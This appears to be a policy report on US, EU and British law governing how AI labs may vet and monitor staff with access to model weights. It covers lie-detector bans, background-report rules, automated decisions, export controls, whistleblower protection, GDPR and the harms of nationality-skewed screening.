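The U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, ask about the result of a test that someone else gave, or punish a person for refusing one. Employees can't sign these rights away in an employment contract. The Labor Department's rules, in *Title 29* of the Code of Federal Regulations, also ban pretending to use a lie detector. An employer breaks the law by hinting that it might use a polygraph during an interview, so a lab can't use a fake machine to get confessions, as psychologists did with volunteers.

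The Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any "similar device (whether mechanical or electrical)" used to judge honesty. Neither the Act nor the rules mention AI, so whether they cover an AI tool depends largely on what it measures. Under the rules, any system that analyses stress in a voice is a lie detector, even if it gives no opinion on honesty. The rules exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise". A lab could therefore use software to score an integrity questionnaire, but not to analyse stress in an applicant's voice.

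Software that reads faces is closer to a polygraph than to a questionnaire. Hinkle (2021) argued in a law journal that the Act could be used to regulate tools that analyse applicants' voices, words and facial movements. The law firm Venable (2024) also notes that the federal definition is broad. A language model that reads a transcript is a harder case, because the lab could describe it as scoring an oral test.

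Massachusetts has its own ban on lie detectors, and a case there raised the question of whether video interview software counts as one. According to HR Dive, a man who applied to the pharmacy chain CVS in 2021 had a video interview on the HireVue platform, and software from another company, Affectiva, analysed his face. He said the platform scored applicants on "reliability, honesty, and integrity". In 2024 a federal court let his claim go ahead, but he and CVS then settled, so the court never decided the question. Several other people have since filed similar suits, Proskauer reports.

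One exception lets an employer ask an employee to take a polygraph while it investigates a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the stolen property, and the employer must reasonably suspect them and give its grounds in a signed statement. Google might have met these conditions in December 2023, when it had a log of Linwei Ding's uploads. But the employee can refuse, the examiner can't ask about political beliefs, and the employer needs other evidence before it punishes anyone. The exception covers only polygraphs, so an AI lie detector would still be illegal.

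Companies whose main business is security may also give polygraph tests to applicants who will guard proprietary information. A contractor that supplies guards to a data centre might qualify, but an AI lab would not. The federal government can test some contractors' staff for counterintelligence purposes, but the Code of Federal Regulations bars the contractors from using that exemption to run tests themselves.

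California is stricter. Its *Labor Code section 432.2* bars private employers from requiring a lie detector or "similar test", even after a theft, and lets them request one only after telling the person their rights in writing. Seyfarth's *Prohibited Polygraph Provides Pecuniary Possibility for Plaintiff-Employee* (2025) describes a marijuana grower whose employer fired him for failing a polygraph after a burglary. A jury awarded him $100,000, and an appeals court upheld the award. California's *Penal Code section 637.3* also requires written consent before anyone analyses a voice for signs of lying, though consent wouldn't make the test legal for a lab under the federal Act.

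### Psychological tests

The Americans with Disabilities Act bans medical examinations before a job offer. After an offer, an employer can examine new staff if it does so for everyone entering the same kind of job. Once people are working, the employer can examine them only for a reason that is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

In *Karraker, Steven L. v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the Seventh Circuit ruled that a personality test given to employees was a medical examination. The company, a furniture and appliance rental chain, required employees seeking promotion to answer 502 questions from the MMPI, a questionnaire that clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that it was only measuring personality, and no psychologist had interpreted the answers. The court still considered the test medical because it was designed partly to reveal mental illness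 and would hurt the prospects of employees with such an illness.

The company chose not to argue that it needed the test for business reasons, so the court didn't decide whether such a need could have justified it. A lab might make that argument for the few employees who can copy its weights. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California. A 2008 post by MTTLR, a technology-law journal, described a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits over such tests.

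The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, doesn't regard tests of honesty, habits, quick temper or poor impulse control as medical. A lab can therefore give applicants an ordinary integrity test, but it would have to wait until after an offer to use the clinical assessments that nuclear sites use. AI that infers traits from messages is legally riskier, since "narcissism" and "paranoia" can be either everyday descriptions or symptoms of a disorder. Renaming the output "stress" might not help a vendor, because in *Karraker* the employer's non-clinical scoring method didn't stop the court from treating the test as medical.

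### Background reports

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report on someone from a company that compiles such reports. The employer must tell the person about the report in a separate document and get their written permission. If the report might lead the employer to reject them, it must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights, wait a reasonable time and then send a final notice, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026). During the wait, an applicant called Zhang Wei could point out that a conviction in the report belonged to a different Zhang Wei.

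California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds duties for reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life. California's *Civil Code section 1786.16* requires the employer to name the agency, describe the nature and scope of the investigation and get written consent. The employer must also provide a box to tick to request a copy of the report, and send any requested copy within three business days of receiving the report. Outside class actions, a person whose employer breaks these rules can recover their losses or $10,000, whichever is more, under the same code's *Section 1786.50-1786.60* (2010).

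A lab that searches court records itself has a lighter duty under *California Civil Code section 1786.53*. It must give the person a copy of what it finds within seven days, unless the person has waived that right on a form. If the lab acts against the person because of the record, it must provide the copy despite the waiver.

California employers generally can't ask about criminal history until they have made a conditional offer. The California Labor Code's *Section 1024.5* (2017) allows them to use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, so a lab could probably check the credit of people who handle weights.

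It is less clear how these rules apply to continuous vetting. A 2019 California bill described it as "ambiguous" whether one consent under ICRAA covers repeated checks or the employer needs a new one each time. A cautious lab that rescreened people every six months, as RAND advises, would ask for consent before each check.

### The complaint about counterintelligence checks

In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence. Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies defend against economic espionage. He said that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", and asked Congress to override the law.

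A report that listed which of a planted agent's contacts had raised suspicion would help the agent's handlers choose a better cover story for the next applicant. But ICRAA doesn't ban the check, and most people who receive a copy of their report will be innocent. The law also has an exception for investigations of suspected wrongdoing, so a lab that has found a suspicious transfer can commission a report without telling the suspect.

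Lyons also overstates how much the law covers. The duty to share a report applies to reports from outside agencies, and the rule for in-house searches covers only records such as arrests, convictions, lawsuits and tax liens. Neither rule would apply if a lab's own investigators looked up an applicant's co-authors, funders and companies. The lab would still have to comply with California's general privacy law, which lets applicants ask for personal information that a large company holds about them, subject to exceptions.

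Just Security proposes a narrower change, in which Congress would override only the procedural rules that hinder screening, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Government help with vetting might also avoid the problem, because officials could give the lab a recommendation without sharing the intelligence behind it.

### When is an AI score a background report?

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which sells software that ranks job applicants, may determine how far these laws reach. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that applicants sued in January 2026, alleging that Eightfold collects data from sources such as social-media profiles and sells employers "hidden" reports that nobody can correct. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the data allegedly includes location and online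 activity, and the software labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert".

Eightfold replies that it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse information supplied by applicants. It asked the court in April to dismiss the case, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). If the applicants win, a vendor that gathers outside data and sells a lab a "risk of disloyalty" score would probably have to follow the same rules as a background-check company. The output of software that a lab runs on its own file-transfer logs looks much less like a report from an outside agency.

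### Monitoring staff

Federal wiretap law bans intercepting the content of calls and messages unless one party consents. Employers usually get that consent by having staff sign a monitoring policy. The related law on stored messages exempts whoever provides the service, so a lab can generally search its own email and chat servers. A log of which account copied which file raises few problems under either law. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a lab using a tool to transcribe such calls would also need consent from the outsiders on the line.

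New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give staff written notice of electronic monitoring. In California, large companies must tell applicants and employees what personal information they collect and why. California employers can't demand the password to someone's personal social-media account, so a lab that wants to analyse posts for signs of resentment would mostly have to rely on public ones.

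An Illinois law regulates the use of fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. A company must explain in writing why it wants them and how long it will keep them, get a signed release, and publish a schedule for destroying them. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Paul Hastings describes a suit that accuses HireVue of breaking this law with its video interviews. A face scanner on the door of a data centre near Chicago would need the same paperwork, including for visiting technicians. The *Open Questions* in the draft SL5 standard list this law, ICRAA and California's privacy act as sources of uncertainty about monitoring in Illinois and California.

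Labour law protects most non-managers when they act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union. An employer can't spy on this activity or make staff think it is. If a tool raised the risk scores of ten engineers who had complained together about their hours, the lab could face a charge before the National Labor Relations Board. Engineers who complain that a model is dangerous to the public have a weaker claim to this protection, because the complaint isn't obviously about their own working conditions.

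### Automated decisions

Most of the rules written specifically for automated decisions come from the states, and several are new.

| State | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California (civil-rights rules) | Discrimination law applies to automated hiring and employment tools; employers keep the records for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California (privacy rules) | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or a human appeal when software largely replaces human judgement | Employers must comply by 1 January 2027 |
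| Illinois | No AI use that has a discriminatory effect; notice when an employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring or dismissal | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado | Duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, with notice and appeal, under a 2024 act | Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate changes |

A lab can avoid California's privacy rules on automated decisions by using a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Someone who approves 200 scores an hour wouldn't qualify. Colorado has changed its law repeatedly, so a lab with staff there has to check which version applies.

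California's legislature also took up SB 947, which would ban employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature at the end of September, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). The governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

The Trump administration opposes many state AI laws and, in a December 2025 executive order, directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so labs have to follow these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them. Federal agencies now also oppose disparate-impact claims, which target neutral-looking rules that hurt one group more than others. Mills reports that the federal government argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcing such claims contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Employees can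 still sue under state law.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how widely that liability could spread. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to companies that used it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software in California. She hasn't ruled that the software was biased. But if her reasoning stands, a vendor in San Francisco could face California claims from people who applied for jobs outside the state. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* adds that a vendor may count as the employer's agent under that law, so employers should check the software they buy.

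### Nationality and export rules

Title VII bans discrimination based on national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. Immigration law bans employers from hiring or firing based on citizenship status. This second ban protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas.

Both laws have security exceptions. Under Title VII, an employer can reject someone who doesn't meet a security requirement, such as a clearance, that a statute or presidential order sets for the job. Employers can consider citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. California's discrimination law has an exception for federal and state security regulations. None of these exceptions allows a lab to reject Chinese engineers based only on its own judgment that they are too risky.

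Export law, by contrast, seems to give employers a reason to consider nationality. According to Just Security, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" may need a licence from the Commerce Department. For example, showing a controlled chip design to an Iranian engineer in San Francisco could count as exporting it to Iran.

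Export rules and discrimination law conflict less than they seem to. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons for export purposes, so the licence rules mostly affect visa holders, whom the ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't protect. Employers risk penalties when they use export rules to justify broader restrictions. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding foreign passports from permanent residents as part of its export checks. Title VII still protects visa holders from discrimination based on national origin. A lab can withhold a controlled file from a Chinese citizen until it has a licence, but it can't reject applicants because their parents came from China.

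### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

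Accounts of the reason differ. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export law, which the Commerce Department had never used before, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's article of the same title. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

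On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with approved organisations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

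For two weeks, a lab had to bar some of its engineers from its best model because of their citizenship, regardless of what its vetting had found. The withdrawal applied only to those two models. Lutnick or a successor could send a similar letter about another lab's model, so labs need to know which staff are foreign persons under export law and be able to cut off their access without shutting down the model.

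### Technology control plans

Chip makers and defence contractors manage deemed exports with technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who can see controlled technology. Just Security recommends that frontier labs build its graded vetting into such plans. The Commerce Department's guidance on these plans also covers physical and information security, training and self-evaluation.

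A lab's plan would have to differ from a chip maker's, because a model can generate controlled information that wasn't in any file. Someone testing whether a model can help design a weapon might receive output that the law restricts. Just Security therefore recommends logging the prompts people give internal models and the models' outputs, as well as which files people open.

The proposal borrows its risk test from arms export rules. Nationality alone doesn't disqualify someone. Reviewers look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, but an engineer with parents in Shanghai will have more of these contacts than one with parents in Ohio. A lab that scored the contacts automatically could face a disparate-impact claim. It would be safer for the lab to ask what each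 contact involved.

Vetting wouldn't remove the need for licences. The lab must apply for each person separately and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers citizens of China. The arms-export rules are stricter, and the policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests excluding those employees from certain weapons-related tests rather than barring them from the models altogether.

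### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft, including by insiders. It also protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated SB 53.

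If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A risk score would be poor evidence of this if the software had counted messages to a regulator as suspicious. SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to journalists, so a lab can still investigate those. But a tool that searches staff messages for a leaker may also find someone's report to the attorney general, and a manager who reads it will have trouble proving that it played no part in a decision to dismiss that person. A sensible lab would exclude the channels used for such reports from the search.

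### A worked case in San Francisco

Suppose a lab in San Francisco is deciding whether to let an engineer copy the weights of its best model. She was born in China and is a permanent resident of the United States. A vendor offers an AI risk score based on court records, social-media posts, work logs, foreign contacts and an interview in which software analyzes her speech for signs of lying.

| What the lab wants to do | May it? | Conditions |
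|---|---|---|
| Track her transfers of weights and score unusual ones | Yes | Include the monitoring in its privacy notice |
| Give her an ordinary integrity questionnaire | Yes | Treat everyone in the role alike |
| Ask about outside jobs and foreign payments | Yes | Ask everyone in the role |
| Search court records itself | With notice | Send her copies within seven days, unless she has waived them |
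| Buy a background report | With consent | Describe its scope, send a copy if she asks, and let her respond before acting on it |
| Let the score largely decide | With notice, from January 2027 | Explain its use, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Give her a clinical personality test | Probably not | The lab would have to show business necessity |
| Analyse her voice for signs of lying | No | Her consent wouldn't make it legal |
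| Add points for her birthplace or name | No | Her birthplace and ancestry can't count against her |
| Add points for a safety report protected by SB 53 | No | The lab can't retaliate for it |

The lab therefore can't buy the score as the vendor sells it. It could have the vendor remove the voice analysis, birthplace and name, and then treat the rest as a background report. The foreign contacts would still need care, because they may indirectly reveal where she was born. If the score came back high, it would be safest for a reviewer to open the records behind it and ask her about them. A reviewer who found an undisclosed company in Shenzhen would have a lawful reason to refuse access, provided the lab would treat an undisclosed company in Toronto the same way.

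If she were a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the lab would also have to determine whether her work involved controlled technology. If it did, the lab would have to keep her away from that technology until it received a licence, even if no check on her had found a problem.

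## What do European and British law allow?

Frontier labs have offices in London, Dublin, Paris and Zurich, and compute providers run data centres across Europe. An engineer in Dublin who can copy a model's weights poses as much risk as one in San Francisco, but a lab can't screen both in the same way. American law mainly bans particular methods, such as the polygraph. In Europe, an employer must usually also show that it needs the information and has no less intrusive way to protect itself.

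The EU's AI Act applies in Dublin and Paris. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU, so the Act doesn't normally cover staff in London or Zurich, though both countries have data protection laws similar to the EU's. The Act still applies if a lab runs the software outside the EU but uses the scores inside it, for example if it scores its Dublin staff on a server in California and uses the results in Dublin.

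### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

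According to the Commission, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. Software may record that an employee is smiling, for example, but may not infer that she is happy. The ban applies to inferences about intentions as well as emotions, and it protects job applicants as well as staff.

An AI lie detector that analysed an applicant's face or voice would therefore probably be illegal. Such software often looks for signs of stress or fear, and the Commission mentions lie detectors as a use of emotion recognition. Both points would weaken any argument a vendor could make that dishonesty isn't an emotion.

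The safety exception wouldn't help a lab much. The Commission says the exception covers protecting life and health, not "property against theft or fraud". A lab could make a serious argument that preventing theft protects lives, because someone might use stolen weights to build a weapon. But the Commission also requires any use under the exception to be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive alternative. Letting fewer people copy the weights is an obvious alternative, and the evidence that lie detectors could identify a thief is weak.

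### The ban on predicting crime from personality

The Act also bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling here means using software to evaluate aspects of a person such as reliability or behaviour. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth and level of debt as examples of the characteristics such a system might use. Stealing weights would be a crime, so a tool that used only an engineer's debts and narcissism score to predict theft seems to fall under the ban.

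It is less clear whether the ban covers an ordinary employer. Its wording isn't limited to the police. The European Commission says it can apply to companies that do police work or have a legal duty to assess the risk of specific crimes, as banks do with money laundering. It doesn't apply to a company protecting its own interests in the ordinary course of business if the link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A lab could rely on this exception, but that would be harder if the vendor had sold the tool as a predictor of trade-secret theft.

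A lab can reduce its legal risk by starting from evidence of a specific incident. The ban covers only predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality, so it wouldn't stop a lab from using AI to help investigate an engineer whose account had sent weights to an unknown server. A European law that required labs to assess their staff for the risk of theft could make labs more likely to fall under the ban.

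### High-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. These systems are legal, but their makers must test and document them. Employers must tell workers before using them and assign trained people to oversee them. A lab that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment didn't postpone the bans on emotion recognition and crime prediction.

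The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples close to what a lab might buy.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background checker that rates applicants as low, medium or high risk | Yes | It profiles people and influences who gets the job |
| Tool that confirms a professional qualification in an official register | No | It only reports a fact |
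| Software that profiles employees' risk of breaking workplace rules | Yes | It monitors their behaviour |
| Software used only to protect company property | No | It isn't used to evaluate staff |

An insider-risk score seems to fit both of the last two rows, because it protects property by profiling employees. The word "exclusively" in the draft probably matters most here. An alert that weights are moving to unapproved storage could stay outside the high-risk category, but a running score for each engineer probably couldn't, especially if managers consulted it when deciding whom to promote or dismiss.

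Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a tool's classification. Splitting the tool into several AI agents doesn't change it either, if their combined output influences a decision about someone. Labs therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to track the weights instead of judging the people who handle them.

### Could a lab claim national security?

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover private companies. If a European intelligence agency asked a lab to run a particular check for national security, that check could fall outside the Act.

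A lab that screens staff on its own initiative has a much weaker claim to the Act's national security exclusion. The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. Theft of a frontier model might threaten those interests, but the lab would also be protecting its own commercial property. The European Commission says that a system with both an excluded and an ordinary purpose must comply with the Act.

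Help from the US government with vetting wouldn't clearly solve this. The Commission discusses private companies that carry out security tasks given to them by EU member states, but says nothing comparable about a company working with the US government.

### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. An engineer who thinks she would lose her job by refusing isn't free to refuse, so European regulators rarely accept consent from employees. A signed monitoring policy is often enough in the United States, but in Europe it mostly serves as proof that the employer told its staff about the monitoring.

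Labs would usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. This involves three steps:

1. The lab identifies a genuine interest, such as preventing the theft of its weights.
2. It shows that the monitoring is necessary for that purpose.
3. It weighs its interest against the employee's rights and reasonable expectations.

The first step is easy for a frontier lab. The second makes the scientific evidence legally important, because a lab can hardly call a tool necessary if nobody has shown that it works. An integrity test would be hard to defend on that ground, while a log of who copied the weights would be much easier to defend.

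Private employers can use criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it, so a lab can't run the same criminal search in every office. AI also has less to search in countries such as France, where courts remove the parties' names from judgments they publish online.

An employer needs a further legal justification to process data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. The Court of Justice has held that this requirement also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly. Software that infers depression from an engineer's messages would probably be processing health data, even if she had never mentioned her health.

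A lab must write a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The assessment describes the monitoring, explains why it is necessary and sets out how the lab will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the lab must also consult the regulator before it starts monitoring.

The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. Dismissal would count, while a brief automatic block on a file transfer probably wouldn't. Employers can't avoid the rule by having someone approve every score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. A reviewer at a lab would need the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the software.

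### Bărbulescu and the 45 pages of messages

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week. When he said he had used the account only for work, his employer produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, dismissed him.

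In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to six, in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. They hadn't established whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages. The ruling lists what national courts should examine:

- whether the employer gave notice before the monitoring began
- how much it monitored, and whether it read the messages or only tracked their flow
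- what reasons it had, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards protected him

The European Court of Human Rights is separate from the EU, and its rulings also matter in Britain and Switzerland. Under its test, counting the gigabytes an engineer sends to each destination is less intrusive than reading her chats. A lab would need much stronger reasons to have a language model read every message.

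Employers can sometimes monitor staff secretly once they have a specific suspicion. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket had found monthly losses of up to about €25,000 and hid cameras above its tills for ten days. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the manager reasonably suspected serious theft, but it warned that the slightest suspicion wouldn't be enough. After the tip about Linwei Ding's startup, a lab in Google's position could probably have searched his activity without telling him, but it couldn't have secretly read everyone's messages just because such a case was possible.

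### The fine on Amazon's warehouses

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over the handheld scanners its workers used. According to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024), the regulator objected to Amazon measuring how long each scanner was inactive and how fast workers scanned items. It also considered it excessive that Amazon kept all this data, and the statistics drawn from it, for every worker for 31 days.

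Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million and found some of the real-time tracking lawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. Some close monitoring can therefore be lawful in France, but an employer still has to justify each measurement and how long it keeps the results.

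Protecting model weights is a stronger reason for monitoring than measuring warehouse productivity, but the need for old records conflicts with limits on how long data should be kept. A slow theft may become visible only over months. The CNIL's 2021 advice on security logs recommends keeping them for six months to a year in most cases, and longer where there is a good reason. Google would have lost the evidence of Ding's first uploads if it had deleted its logs after a year. A lab could keep records of large transfers and access to weights for longer, and delete records of ordinary activity sooner.

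### Works councils

In several European countries, elected staff representatives, often organised as works councils, have a say in workplace monitoring. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, even if that isn't the technology's main purpose. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A compute provider with a data centre in Frankfurt might have to negotiate over an activity monitor that its American sites had introduced without negotiation.

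French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council but don't need its agreement. A court can still stop a project if the company skips the consultation. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to pilot before its council had given an opinion.

Switzerland gives staff representatives less power, but it bans systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour at work. Monitoring for another purpose, such as security, can be legal if the employer designs it so that it doesn't harm workers' health or restrict their freedom of movement. This distinction affects labs with researchers in Zurich, because a tool that tracks the movement of model weights has a clearer security purpose than one that assesses people's habits.

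A security team may worry that explaining a monitor to staff representatives will help a thief avoid it. Members of German works councils are legally required to keep business secrets, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Negotiation could also improve the tool, because staff know which late-night transfers are part of their work.

### Britain after the 2025 Act

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, then loosened parts of it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act makes it easier for employers to let software make decisions without human involvement, provided there are safeguards, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. Employers must tell people about important automated decisions and let them respond, challenge the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter rules still apply if the decision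 uses sensitive data, such as health information.

The 2025 Act also lets companies use personal data when necessary to prevent crime, without the balancing step that legitimate interest normally requires. A lab could use this basis for monitoring access to its weights. If it did, it couldn't let software alone use that data to make a serious decision about someone, such as dismissing them.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), tells employers to have a clear purpose for monitoring workers, use the least intrusive way to achieve it, explain the monitoring to workers and keep only relevant data. Employers must also assess the impact of high-risk monitoring and give workers their data on request, though exemptions can apply. Since 19 June 2026 employers have also needed a formal process for data protection complaints, which contractors and agency workers can use too, according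 to Crossland Solicitors' *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

British employers can ask any applicant for a basic criminal record check, which shows only convictions that the law still requires people to disclose ("unspent" convictions). They have less freedom than American employers to consider citizenship, because British discrimination law treats nationality as part of race.

### Sentiment analysis in Dublin, Paris and London

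Suppose a lab wants software to read its staff's work messages and flag people who sound resentful. The software uses only text and gives the security team a weekly score for each person.

| Question | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it banned as emotion recognition? | No, but adding voices or typing rhythm would make it illegal | No equivalent ban |
| Is it a high-risk system? | Probably, with duties from December 2027 | No equivalent category |
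| What is the likely legal basis? | Legitimate interest, with the balancing step | The same, or preventing crime if the tool is necessary |
| Can the lab run it on everyone in secret? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Does the lab have to involve staff representatives? | Yes in many cases, with the strongest rights in Germany | Usually only if an agreement with staff requires it |
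| Can the score alone get someone dismissed? | Generally not | Only with safeguards, and not if the lab relies on preventing crime |

The EU's emotion ban prohibits a lab from inferring anger from the way an engineer types. The ban doesn't cover inferences from the content of her writing, even though that may reveal more about her. The European Commission explicitly places text-based sentiment analysis outside the ban.

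Data protection law would probably be the bigger obstacle in all three cities. The software would read messages about illness, union activity and safety complaints as well as resentful ones, and there is little evidence that tone helps identify thieves. A regulator could reasonably ask why the lab hadn't just tracked its weights. The lab would have a better case if it searched one engineer's work messages after a suspicious transfer, for a limited period and under a policy staff already knew about.

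## What harm can screening do?

A screening method can be legal in both San Francisco and Dublin and still harm the people it covers. Some of these harms also weaken security, because a lab that drives out good engineers or frightens staff into silence loses people who might have noticed a theft.

### Excluding the wrong people

An innocent person can lose access because screening software mistakes them for someone else, or because it counts a common trait, such as having relatives abroad, against them. The second error would affect a large part of the AI workforce.

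*Voices of Innovation*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 217 leading AI researchers in the United States from their publications between 2010 and 2021. About 70% were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and 50 came from China. About 74% worked at universities and most were late in their careers or retired, so they aren't typical lab staff. But labs also depend heavily on immigrants. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers he named were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

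A screening tool can disproportionately flag people who grew up in a particular country even if it doesn't use birthplace data. Suppose 200 people can access a lab's weights, and 50 of them grew up in China. Suppose also that a tool that counts contacts in China flags 20% of those 50 (ten people) and 2% of the other 150 (three people). People who grew up in China would then make up a quarter of the group but 77% of those flagged, even if all 200 were innocent.

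The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows what can happen when investigators concentrate on one country. MIT Technology Review reporters Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021) found 77 cases with nearly 150 defendants, almost 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the economic espionage law. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by the time of the report, though others were abroad or awaiting trial.

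Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding links to Chinese institutions, and several of those cases failed. The University of Tennessee dismissed Anming Hu, an engineering professor, before a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Four months later the department dropped its charges against Gang Chen of MIT. Prosecutors also charged real spies, such as Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. But they had evidence that Xu had attempted theft, while the cases against Hu and Chen were about what the two had or hadn't disclosed.

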